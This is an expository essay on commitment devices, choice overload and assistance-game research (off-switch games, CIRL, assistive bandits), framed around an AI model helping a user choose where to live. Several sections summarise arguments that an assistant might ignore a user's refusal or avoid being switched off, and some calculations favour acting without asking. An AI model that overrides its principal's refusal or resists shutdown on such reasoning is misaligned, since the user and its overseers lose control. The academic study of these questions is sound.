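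Toussaert gave many participants a free choice regardless of what they had asked for, to see how those who wanted to be bound would behave without the restriction. Of the 27 with the self-control ranking, one read the story, compared with a quarter of the others. Resisting it may still have hurt their performance on the task. Across the whole sample, 52% of those with no access answered every prompt correctly, against 32% of those with a free choice. After adjustment for people's rankings, the gap was about as large but only marginally significant. An assistant that drops a block because the user has never tried to get round it may therefore remove something she values.

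Her participants predicted their own behaviour well, but less than an hour ahead. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) followed 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest for four weeks. They offered each member a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they visited at least 8, 12 or 16 times. People with no self-control problem have no reason to accept the condition, since it can only cost them money. Yet 64% accepted it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16. Members who received the 12-visit condition by lottery averaged about three and a half extra visits.

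They also offered people $80 on condition that they visit *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% accepted. About half of the people who took contracts to go more also took contracts to go less, according to Carrera and colleagues' later summary. Few people can have a self-control problem in both directions. Carrera and colleagues argue that many misjudged what the contracts were worth, and they rule out the possibility that people simply confused the two types.

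The experimenters also had a second measure of self-knowledge. Someone who expects to visit eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at $8. If she would pay more than that for it, she values the encouragement to exercise as well as the money. By this measure, members on average wanted help to exercise more, but those who wanted it most were no more likely to take the contracts. When the experimenters told some members how often they had actually visited and that people at this gym tend to overestimate their visits, those members wanted more help but took fewer contracts, presumably because they realised they might miss the target.

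Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who took the contracts lost an average of $8 to $19 each, depending on the target. Some missed the target and forfeited the $80. Others put off going, then crowded their visits into the final days. A small payment for every visit would have raised attendance by the same amount far more efficiently. The user with an exam might likewise do better with a modest reward for each evening of study than with a large penalty for missing a monthly total.

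Outside the gym, errors of this kind can be expensive for people with little to spare. In *When Commitment Fails*, low-income savers chose their own instalment plan and the penalty for missing a payment. Average savings rose a great deal, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because the penalties they chose were too weak to keep them on the plan. When a user asks to be restricted, her request is therefore some evidence that she expects temptation, but much weaker evidence that the restriction she proposes will help her.

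### The cost of leaving options open

A user who expects no temptation may still gain from having fewer options, because open ones take effort to maintain. In *Keeping Doors Open*, Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely (2004) had people play a computer game with three doors and a limited number of clicks. Clicks behind a door earned small sums. In one version, neglected doors shrank and eventually vanished. Players spent clicks keeping them open and earned less as a result. A user looking for a flat might similarly pay a second holding deposit mainly because the landlord has set a deadline.

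People may also enjoy a thing less while they can still exchange it. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert (2002) had photography students choose one of two prints to keep. Students who could swap prints over the next few days liked their choice less than those who could not, and students did not foresee this. The choice was minor and the follow-up short, so we can only guess how large any effect on housing would be. If the effect carries over, a trial stay will make a district seem slightly worse than a year's lease would, and the assistant should not treat mild disappointment in a furnished room as proof that the district is wrong for the user.

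The evidence that long menus put people off is more contested. In the best-known study, shoppers passed a table with either 6 or 24 jams, and 12% of them bought a jam from the small display against 2% from the large one. Some later replications failed. One meta-analysis found an average effect of zero, while another found a robust effect under certain conditions, including when people are unsure of their preferences.

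*A Better Test of Choice Overload* (Dean, Ravindran and Stoye, 2024) argues that most studies require too much evidence to detect overload. They check whether people are more likely to choose nothing from a larger menu, when a larger menu should make that much less likely. If each shopper had an independent 2% chance of liking any given jam enough to buy it, about 11% would buy from a display of 6 jams and 38% from a display of 24. If only 20% bought from the larger display, that would be a sign of overload, but the usual test would miss it because more people still bought jam than at the smaller display.

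In their own experiment, 1,832 people could keep $3.50 or switch to an amount written as a sum in words, such as "three plus zero plus nine minus two". Only two of the twelve sums were worth more than $3.50. Each person saw the full list and nine short menus of one or two sums. On average, 71% kept the $3.50 when the menu was short and 22% when it was full, but the full list always contained the better sums and most short menus did not. On several short menus that included a better sum, people kept the $3.50 significantly less often than on the full list, which is consistent with overload. The results fit people choosing rationally, except that some fall back on the $3.50 when there is more to work through. This seems to begin with just two sums.

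These participants knew they wanted more money and only had to do the arithmetic. The result shows that people can fail at comparing options even when they know what they want. A user who is also unsure what she likes probably has a harder task, so a shortlist of twelve flats may lead her to stay where she is without deciding to.

### When she asks to be released

In October, the user tells the assistant not to help her move to the lively district before her exam, even if she asks, and in mid-January she asks. Strotz's model gives the assistant no neutral way to choose between the two instructions. Gul and Pesendorfer's model favours the October instruction, but only if she is asking in January because of a craving. If she has discovered that she likes street life, she gave the October instruction without knowing this, and holding her to it does her no good.

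Some facts bear on which it is.

| | More likely temptation | More likely discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Her forecast in October | She said she would ask in the winter, after a dull week | She said noise would stop her sleeping, and it hasn't |
| When she asks | Late on Friday, but not on Sunday | On several ordinary days over a fortnight |
| When she wants to move | This weekend or not at all | In a month would suit her equally well |
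| The exam | She would rather not talk about it | She explains where and when she would study |
| New experience | None | Two weeks in a friend's flat above a bar |

The preferred moving date is informative because β favours the present over everything later. When both the fun and the cost are a month away, a tempted person should return to her October view. The test isn't conclusive, since the prospect of a lively spring can also be tempting. Her forecast deserves weight if she described what would happen, but less if she only asked for the block, because many gym members signed up to be bound in both directions.

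The harm from each mistake depends on how long the block lasts. Suppose the exam is two months away and moving under temptation would do her 30 units of harm in lost study. If she has really discovered a taste for the lively district, keeping her in the quiet one does 6 units of harm a month, or 12 in total. The assistant should then hold to the block if the chance that she is acting on temptation is above 12/42, or about 29%. If the block ran for eight months, wrongly holding to it would do 48 units of harm, and the chance would have to be above about 62%.

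The assistant can also keep the block for two weeks and then reconsider. At a 40% chance that she is tempted, releasing her at once has an expected loss of 12, and holding the block until the exam has an expected loss of 7.2. If the assistant can tell after two weeks whether she is tempted, the expected loss falls to 1.8. If it can't, it can keep the block until the exam, and she is no worse off than if it had planned to do so from the start. But if she can argue her way out of the block, the tempting option is still available to her, and she may spend the two weeks working out how to argue for release.

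She and the assistant can avoid much of this by agreeing in October on what would release her. Amador and colleagues' trade-off arises only because nobody else can check the person's taste, so a condition the assistant can check is more useful than a promise to be reasonable. She might tell it to help her move if she asks on three Sundays running, or if she has spent a week in the lively district and kept to her study timetable there. The assistant should also tell her that it can decline to search for flats or write to landlords, but can't stop her from opening a rental site herself.

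Amador and colleagues point out that the same mathematics describes a paternalist who cares about someone but disagrees with her preferences. An assistant that thought the user should live quietly could call her wish to move a temptation and calculate a restriction in the same way. The block differs from paternalism because she asked for it, so the assistant should apply it only to the move she named and let it lapse on the day of the exam.

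## Assistance games and the value of deferring to the user

When the user asks in January to be released from her October instruction, the assistant can act on its own estimate of what is good for her, or it can defer by leaving the decision to her. Computer scientists study this choice with assistance games, models in which a person and an assistant share a reward that the assistant is uncertain about. Their best-known result is that an assistant unsure of what the user wants should let her decide, but the proof assumes that she knows what she wants.

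### One reward, two players

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that most later work builds on. A game consists of:

- a set S of states of the world, such as which flats are free and what the user has signed;
- a set of actions for the user and another for the assistant;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
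- a set Θ of reward parameters, where each θ in Θ describes one thing the user might want;
- a reward R(s, a, b; θ), which depends on the state s, the user's action a, the assistant's action b and the parameter θ;
- a probability distribution over the first state and θ, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

Chance draws the first state and θ. The user sees θ and the assistant does not, though both know how likely each θ was. In every round, both players see the state and act, and both receive the same reward. They try to maximise the expected value of the sum

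Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ; θ)

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) restates the definition almost unchanged. In the housing example, θ would represent which district suits the user. The assistant has no preference of its own between the districts, and it scores well only if the user scores well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and should learn that the person wants coffee, without wanting any itself.

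Because the reward is shared, the user has a reason to teach the assistant. In another of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But the robot might take that as a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, worth 1, the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. An assistant that assumed she was making what she liked best would misread her choice.

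Games in which each player has private information are usually very hard to solve. Here the only private information is θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this makes the problem much easier. The assistant needs to remember only the present state and its current belief about θ, rather than everything that has happened. With two districts, that belief is a single number, like the 0.6 in the lease calculation.

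### Deferring hands over a menu

The simplest assistance game has one decision. In the version in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the assistant can take an action worth U to the user, do nothing, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch the assistant off. She knows U, but the assistant has only a probability for each value U might take.

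Without consulting her, the assistant can get E[U] by acting or 0 by doing nothing, so its best result is the larger of the two. If it defers, she approves when U is positive and refuses when it is negative, so the result is max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as E[U] and at least as large as 0, which gives

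Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) ≥ 0

Here Δ is what the assistant gains by deferring. It is strictly positive whenever the assistant is uncertain whether U is positive or negative.

This is the option-value formula again, with "act" and "do not act" as the two later choices. In Kreps's terms, an assistant that acts leaves the user a menu with one item, while an assistant that defers leaves her {act, do not act}. A user who will know her taste when she chooses can't be worse off with the longer menu.

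Suppose the assistant could sign a lease for the user today, and the lease has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to her and a 0.4 probability of being worth −12. Signing for her is worth 6 − 4.8 = 1.2 on average. If the assistant defers, she signs only when the lease is good for her, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The difference of 4.8 is the expected loss she avoids by refusing a bad lease.

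The gain from deferring shrinks as the assistant grows more confident about what the user wants. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking is worth 10 on average and deferring to her is worth 18. If the value is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 on average and deferring 40.5, a gain of only 0.5.

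The value of deferring depends on her refusal carrying information about U. If she pressed the switch at random, deferring would yield an average of the payoffs from acting and doing nothing, which can't exceed the higher of the two.

### How wrong the user can be

Now suppose the user errs with chance e, refusing a good lease or approving a bad one. She collects the 6 only when she is right about a good lease, and suffers the 4.8 when she is wrong about a bad one. Deferring is then worth

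6(1 − e) − 4.8e = 6 − 10.8e

This falls to 1.2, the value of signing without asking, when e is about 0.44. At that point, her refusal is such weak evidence that the lease still looks worth signing. The more confident the assistant is at the start, the lower the value of e at which this happens.

| Chance that the lease is good | Best result without asking | Deferring to a user who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
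|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (do nothing) | 5 | 45% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 5.6 | 8 | 23% |
| 0.95 | 8.9 | 9.5 | 6% |

An error rate of 44% is barely better than a coin toss. Most people judge most things more accurately than that, but a user who has not found her taste may be near that rate. She has never lived in either district, so when the assistant asks her to approve a lease in the quiet one, her approval may reflect her mood that afternoon more than how she will feel in February. If her answer is no better than a coin toss, deferring is worth 0.6, half as much as signing.

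Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and write that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. They mostly study a milder kind of error, in which a person often makes mistakes that would do her little harm but seldom makes one that would do her much. This is a good description of someone who knows her taste and answers in a hurry. It fits the user less well, because she doesn't know how she sleeps above a bar, so she is unreliable on the question that matters most.

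They also derive a formula for cases where the assistant's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(correction)

The slope is how much the user's chance of approving rises when the action becomes slightly better for her. A correction is any answer that overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is large when the assistant is unsure and the user's answers track what is good for her. The second is the expected loss from corrections if they came at random. Uncertainty alone, however great, doesn't justify deferring, because if the user's answers don't track U at all, the first term is zero and deferring can only do harm.

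An assistant can sometimes lower the error rate by changing what it proposes. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) models the effort a user needs to evaluate a proposal and factors it into the choice of what to propose. The user can hardly judge from a floor plan what a year in the quiet district would be like, but she can reliably say whether she wants to spend Tuesday evening walking around it.

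Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that making an assistant always very unsure of itself makes it readier to defer but less useful, because it ignores what it has good reason to believe. The loss grows with the number of actions the assistant can choose from. For example, an assistant with two hundred listings and no opinion about any of them would have to ask the user about every one.

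### Asking without obeying

Neth argues that even an assistant built along these lines might not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information by the statistician I. J. Good. In 1967, Good proved that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, provided that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth doubts both conditions. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst case can reasonably turn down evidence that might mislead. Exact updating is also computationally intractable, so a real assistant can only approximate it, and a sufficiently sophisticated one would allow for its own errors.

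His second objection bears more directly on the user. Rob may mishear Alice, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. If Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel, booking without asking becomes the better choice once the error rate exceeds about 1.2%. At 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7 and booking is worth 40. If Alice then refused, Rob would put the chance that she wants the hotel at only 16%. He would still book it, because she stands to gain 45 on average if she wants it and lose only 5 if she does not.

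Neth points out that all of Good's conditions hold in this case. Rob is always willing to hear Alice's answer and objects only to being bound by it. Deferring differs from learning because it also takes away Rob's option of going ahead after Alice refuses. An assistant could therefore ask the user about every flat and then ignore her answers.

Neth accepts that Rob is right to book if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable, but observes that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from having to specify correctly what people want. If deference depends on the assistant's initial beliefs about what people want, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is probably just as hard. An assistant that started out believing that nearly everyone sleeps better on a quiet street would overrule the users for whom that is false.

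The figure of 1.2% is so low because Rob thinks Alice has little to lose. With the lease, where a mistake would do more harm than a success would do good, the user can be wrong far more often before deferring stops being worthwhile. Neth's objection therefore matters most when an assistant is confident that its plan is nearly harmless. He also concedes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility, so the calculation describes an ideal assistant, and existing ones may behave better or worse.

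Google, OpenAI and Anthropic avoid the problem more crudely by requiring their assistants to ask for confirmation before paying, so the assistants do not have to work out whether asking is worthwhile. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) formalizes such a rule. In its model, an instruction to shut down ranks strictly above the task, so no benefit from finishing the task, however large, can outweigh it. This protects a user's right to say no while she is still discovering her taste, but it does not make her better informed.

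Even a user who reasons perfectly may know less about the world than the assistant does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies this case and finds that the best assistant sometimes avoids being switched off. Suppose the photographs of a flat show a bar on the ground floor, and the assistant knows that it closed last month. A user who wants quiet and doesn't know this would wrongly refuse the flat. The assistant could tell her that the bar has closed. In this model, more communication never lowers the players' expected reward, but a limited amount can make the best assistant defer less. An assistant that can explain everything relevant before it asks is in a better position than one that sends a single notification.

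### Leaving the filling until she comes home

The off-switch game ends after one decision. In longer games, the assistant can also choose the order of its actions. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that has to make a pie but does not know which filling the user wants, and she is busy elsewhere. The robot makes the dough, which every pie needs, and leaves the filling until she can tell it which one she wants.

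They contrast this with reward learning, in which a system first works out what a person wants and then acts on the result. Such a system has to ask about the filling before it starts or guess, because it can't plan around an answer that will arrive halfway through. In an assistance game, one plan covers both learning and acting. The robot compares complete plans, including what it would do after each possible answer, and leaves the filling open because it can make a better choice later.

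The same reasoning limits how many questions the robot asks. In another of the paper's kitchen examples, the robot does not know whether the person wants wormy apples in the compost or in the bin, and it asks only if it finds some.

Suppose the user is on a long flight and can't answer messages. The assistant can still collect her references, draft an application and arrange viewings in both districts, since she will need these whichever district she prefers. It should wait to pay the deposit unless the flat would be gone before she lands. This plan depends on her knowing which district she prefers when she arrives. If she still doesn't know, a furnished room would have served her better.

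### Ten to the power of 400 houses

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, typically with ten or so possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a much larger one in the building game Minecraft, in which an assistant helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. The grid is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Every correct block earns a point and every wrong one loses a point.

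The first assistant was trained with PPO, a standard learning method. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. In tests with a simulated builder, it contributed 0% of the house. An assistant that is unsure of the goal can thus learn to avoid every commitment, which keeps the user's options open but doesn't help them.

The paper's method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts the rewards and the builder's next moves, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan ahead.

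| Simulated builder | Share of house completed | Builder's own block moves | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant started with work that required little knowledge of the goal, such as digging out the foundations after a player outlined them. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra row.

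This is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully while it is still unsure. But breaking a misplaced block restores the point lost by placing it, so the assistant could safely guess and let the player correct it, whereas signing a year's lease is much harder to undo. The players also had the house plan in front of them, so when they broke a block, it was a reliable sign that the block was wrong.

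### Goals that move

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) argues that conversations with assistants differ from a house-building game with a fixed plan, because people revise what they want as they talk and nobody can list the possibilities in advance. Its Open-Universe Assistance Games replace the single fixed θ with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. A shopper may begin with "buy cake ingredients", then decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, then rule out dairy. The reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

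Nobody can solve such a game exactly, so a method called GOOD approximates the solution. A language model reads the latest exchange, proposes sets of goals that would fit it and discards earlier sets that no longer fit. In one version, it then compares the remaining sets in pairs, judging which is likelier given the conversation. A set that wins often scores high, and the assistant acts on it. The assistant can also bring up sets it is unsure about with the user. In tests on shopping, household and coding tasks, GOOD matched users' wishes better than methods that did not track goals explicitly, although language models played the users and did most of the evaluation.

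GOOD could track the changing goals of a user who started with "somewhere quiet" and ended with "ten minutes from a bar". It lists the goals in plain English, so she could read and correct them. But GOOD adds a goal to the list in the same way whether she discovered it, constructed it when the assistant asked, or gave in to a temptation.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) also allows preferences to change, and proves how well a user and an assistant can learn to work together. In each round, the user sees her current preference and acts. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, responds, and then learns the reward they both received. This is difficult because her actions have direct effects as well as signaling what she wants, and the two start with no agreement on what the signals mean. If she saves a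 listing, for instance, the assistant has to learn whether that means "book a viewing" or "find me more like this".

The benchmark is the best pair of fixed strategies the two players could have chosen in hindsight. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient methods that, over enough rounds, earn on average at least about 63% of what that pair would have earned. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. Any shortfall from 63% shrinks faster if the players agree on a code beforehand, so an assistant could benefit from explaining on the first day how it will interpret a saved listing.

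The preferences in this model may change in any order, but that order must be fixed before the game begins. If preferences can respond to what happened in earlier rounds, the guarantee is fundamentally limited. For example, the theorem doesn't cover a user who comes to like street life because the assistant booked her a room above a bar.

### When she can't rank them

The models so far give the user a complete ranking, so for any two options she either prefers one or finds them equally good. Benavoli and colleagues drop this assumption and let some pairs be incomparable to her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) names limits on her reasoning and having several standards of value at once as possible causes. She might rank the quiet district higher for her work and the lively one higher for her friendships, with no settled way to weigh one against the other.

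Incomparable options differ from equally good ones. If the user found two flats equally good, £10 off the rent of one would decide the matter, but if she can't compare them, she will be just as torn after the discount. An assistant could use a small change like this as a rough test of whether she finds the options equal or incomparable.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the assistant, because she may choose at random and reverse herself the next time. The assistant counts these reversals as errors, which gives it less reason to defer to her. Suppose she picks at random on the 40% of questions where she can't compare the options, and errs 5% of the time on the rest. Her overall error rate appears to be 23%. Suppose also that the assistant is 90% sure she should sign a lease, which has the same stakes as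 before (+10 or −12), and that she would judge it with only a 5% chance of error. Signing is worth 7.8 and deferring 8.5, so the assistant should ask her. If it assumes a 23% error rate, however, it values deferring at only about 6.7 and signs without asking.

Much of the data used to train language models has this flaw, according to Benavoli and colleagues, because people who compare two answers usually have to pick one. They propose letting people say that they can't compare the options, and letting the assistant represent preferences with gaps. The assistant should therefore accept and remember the answer "I can't choose between these." It should then find out whether the user can't choose because she lacks experience, which a few weeks in each district might fix, or because two things she cares about conflict, which might still be true after any number of trials.

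### What the user is supposed to know

Even if the user's ranking is incomplete, she knows it and the assistant does not. By definition, the user in the standard game observes the preference parameter θ and the assistant does not. Ma and colleagues let goals change, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences vary from round to round, but in both cases she still knows what she wants at each moment. The value of deferring to her comes entirely from this knowledge, which the assistant lacks.

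Suppose she has no such advantage. She thinks, as the assistant does, that the lease has a 0.6 chance of being good for her, and neither of them can know more until she has lived there. If the assistant defers, she calculates the same value, 1.2, and approves. Deferring is then worth 1.2, the same as signing without her, instead of 6. She still has every option, but she has to choose before she has learned anything. An assistant that takes her approval as proof that the district suits her will stop looking for evidence when she most needs it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) finds that an assistant that ignores that a person is still learning can leave her worse off than no assistant at all.

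## Assisting a user who is still learning

Lawrence Chan, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues modeled a user who does not yet know what she likes. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, the user and the assistant share one reward, as in any assistance game, but she learns how much she likes an option only by trying it. Chan compares this to divisive foods such as durian, which people can hardly judge before tasting them.

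### Bandits and regret

In a bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses among options without knowing how good each one is on average. Each choice earns a reward that varies from one try to the next, and from it she learns only about the option she chose. She therefore has to divide her choices between options she is unsure about and the best one so far.

Her regret is the reward she misses by not choosing the best option every time:

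regret = Σₖ (μ* − μₖ) · Tₖ

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, μₖ is the average reward of option k, and Tₖ is the number of times she chose option k. If a week in the lively district is worth 8 on average and a week in the quiet one is worth 5, ten weeks in the quiet district add 30 to her regret. A strategy is consistent if regret per round falls to zero in the long run. Even then, total regret keeps growing, at best logarithmically with the number of rounds, because nobody can find the best option without sometimes choosing a worse one.

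In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The user suggests an option, based on everything she has tried.
2. The assistant chooses an option, which may be a different one.
3. The user sees how good that option was, and the assistant does not.

Suppose the user rents a room by the week. Each week she names a district, the assistant books a room there or elsewhere, and she stays in it. The assistant knows which district she named and where it booked the room, but not how well she slept there.

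### A user who knows, and a user who is finding out

If the user already knows her taste and only slips now and then, the assistant can book whatever she has suggested most often. Her expected regret then never exceeds

Σₖ (μ* − μₖ) / (√f* − √fₖ)²

where f* is the share of her suggestions that name her best option, fₖ is the share that name option k, and the sum covers all the other options. If she names the right district 80% of the time and the wrong one costs her 3 a week, the limit is 3/0.2 = 15, however long she stays. If the assistant simply booked what she asked for, she would lose 0.6 a week on average and pass 15 after 25 weeks.

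A learner is harder to help. She sees the rewards, but the assistant sees only her suggestions. Even so, Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can be consistent if she most often suggests the option with the best average so far. The assistant has to make her try every option repeatedly, at a declining rate, and follow her most frequent suggestion the rest of the time. For example, it could book the less familiar district in weeks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Those weeks make up 10% of the first hundred but only 1% of the first ten thousand, so she keeps learning about the district while the average loss per week from these trials shrinks towards zero.

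### How copying her can trap them both

Without those scheduled weeks, an assistant that follows the user's most frequent suggestion can end up booking the worse district permanently. Suppose a week in the quiet district is always worth 5, and the user knows this. A week in the lively district is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 8 on average, but she doesn't know that. She suggests the lively district first, out of curiosity, and then always suggests the district with the better average so far. The assistant books the district she has suggested most often and breaks ties by following her latest suggestion.

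Her first week has a one-in-five chance of being bad. If it is, her average for the lively district is 0, so she asks for quiet in week 2. The counts are level, and the assistant books quiet. She learns nothing about the lively district from a quiet week, so she asks for quiet in every later week too. From then on, she loses an average of 3 a week. Because this happens at least one time in five, the expected regret per week never falls below 0.6.

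This user would have been stuck with the quiet district even without the assistant. The assistant does more damage if she sometimes experiments. On her own, a user who occasionally tried the lively district on a whim would change her mind after a few good weeks there. An assistant that copies her most frequent choice treats that request as a mistake and books the quiet district again, which blocks the experiments she needs in order to learn.

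The scheduled weeks can change her mind about the lively district. If weeks 4 and 9 there are both good, her average for it rises to 6.7, and she starts asking for it in week 10. The assistant still counts all her earlier requests, so it doesn't switch until week 16, when the two totals are equal. An assistant that gave more weight to her recent requests would switch sooner.

### A poor learner who signals well

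The best learners are not the easiest users to help. "Win-stay, lose-shift" is a crude strategy for choosing between options that are either good or bad each time. The user stays after a good result and switches to another option at random after a bad result. Suppose she follows this rule with two districts, and a week is good 80% of the time in one and 50% of the time in the other. She leaves the better district after a fifth of her weeks there and the worse one after half, so in the long run she keeps spending two-sevenths of her time in the worse district.

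However, the assistant can infer how the last week went from her next request, because she asks to stay if the week was good and to move if it was bad. The assistant can therefore reconstruct every result, treat her requests only as evidence of those results, and choose districts using the best known bandit strategy. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair then does as well as any learner could. A user who named one district to mean "good" and another to mean "bad" would be just as easy to help. An assistant that can talk should therefore ask how the week went as well as where she wants to go next.

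They also put a floor under how much she must reveal. If there are N options and the assistant may pick a wrong one with a chance of at most f, her suggestions so far must carry at least

(1 − f) · log₂ N − 1

bits of information about which option is best, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. With four options and a 10% chance of error, that is 0.8 bits. With sixteen, it is 2.6. She can't reveal what she has not experienced, so an assistant that always books its current best guess will not reach the slowest possible growth in regret.

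### Four options and fifty rounds

To measure how much an assistant helps, Chan and colleagues simulated users who chose among four options for 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of 1 or 0, with a fixed probability that neither the user nor the assistant knew at the start. The team trained a neural network to assist each of five kinds of learner, then tested it on learners of the same kind and of other kinds. Some assistants had trained with a user who already knew her preferences but sometimes made mistakes. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help.

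| How the user learns | Assistant with the right model of her | Assistant that assumes she knows her taste |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.8 | −2.0 |
| Thompson sampling (chooses each option as often as she thinks it is the best) | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Upper credible limit (a psychological model that favours uncertain options) | +2.4 | +1.3 |
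| Gittins index (close to the best possible) | −0.7 | −1.5 |

With the right assistant, the win-stay, lose-shift user had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. The near-perfect learner did slightly worse with help, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training.

Assistants with the wrong model of how a user learns often did harm. In 15 of the 25 pairings of a user with an assistant trained for a different kind of learner, the user did worse than with no help. The user who mostly chose the option with the best average so far benefited only from the assistant trained for her. But that assistant helped every kind of learner except the near-perfect one, so it may be a reasonable default when it is unclear how a user learns. Consistent with the theory, users whose first five choices revealed more about their best option tended to have lower regret with help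 (correlation −0.82).

In another version, the assistant decides each round whether to choose by itself or let the user choose. After training, the assistant first tried the options evenly so that she could learn what each was like, then let her choose and watched what she picked, and finally kept choosing what seemed to be her favourite. It began by trying the options evenly only if it had trained with a learner. For the flat, this would mean booking her some nights in each district, letting her choose freely for a few weeks, and only then looking for a lease.

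### Chan's second thoughts

Years later, Chan published a critical review of the paper. Chan still holds that people often learn their preferences only by experience, and that an assistant has to allow for this, but suggests that the paper's setting may be too simple to be interesting. Chan now considers the trap the result worth keeping, finds it obvious that a user who signals well is easy to help, and regards the information bound as mostly a display of competence.

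Chan also faults the paper for avoiding the practical question. The neural network learned to assist each simulated learner, but nobody extracted a method that a designer could apply to real people, and the paper has no data from them. Chan thinks almost no one in AI safety has built on it, because models of this type are too hard to apply to large systems. By 2022, developers were training language models on people's ratings of answers, without explicitly allowing for raters who were unsure of their preferences.

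These criticisms weaken the numbers more than the warning. The regret of 3.5 applies to an invented learner, but a user can fall into the trap just by giving up on something after a bad first try. Participants in the invented-fruit experiment had even less evidence against the good options they left untried.

Another objection is that the model lets the algorithm overrule the person. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) points out that this is unsuitable for decisions such as medical ones. Housing is similar. A user who asked for a quiet room and found herself above a bar would have good reason to stop using the assistant, even if the placement was meant to help her learn what she likes. A real assistant would have to propose the scheduled weeks and explain them, and she might say no.

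### What a learner's choices reveal

Several later papers leave out the assistance and consider only what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning. Learning can make her preferences easier to infer. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, imagine two buttons, one that usually gives an apple and one that usually gives a banana. If a person knows both her taste and the odds, her choices reveal less as the buttons become less reliable. When each button gives either fruit half the time, she has no reason to prefer one, and her choices reveal nothing. But a learner who doesn't know the odds presses the same button again after a fruit she likes and switches after one she dislikes, so the change in her behaviour reveals her taste.

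However, the observer has to know that the person is learning. In a small grid world with 25 possible sets of goals, an observer starts with a 4% chance of naming the right one. When Giles and Chan had the observer assume that a learner's behaviour was fixed, its chance was still barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations. An observer that allowed for learning but got the details wrong usually did much better.

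Once a renter settles on one district, an assistant learns little more from her choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies learners whose regret per round falls to zero. It proves that, in general, an observer can learn which option such a person likes best and nothing else. If she always chooses the quiet district, she may dislike the lively one or find it just as good, so the assistant has no basis for choosing a second-best district if the quiet one is full. It can recover her full ranking if she keeps choosing every option at a rate that reflects how good she thinks it is, but few people keep renting in districts they dislike.

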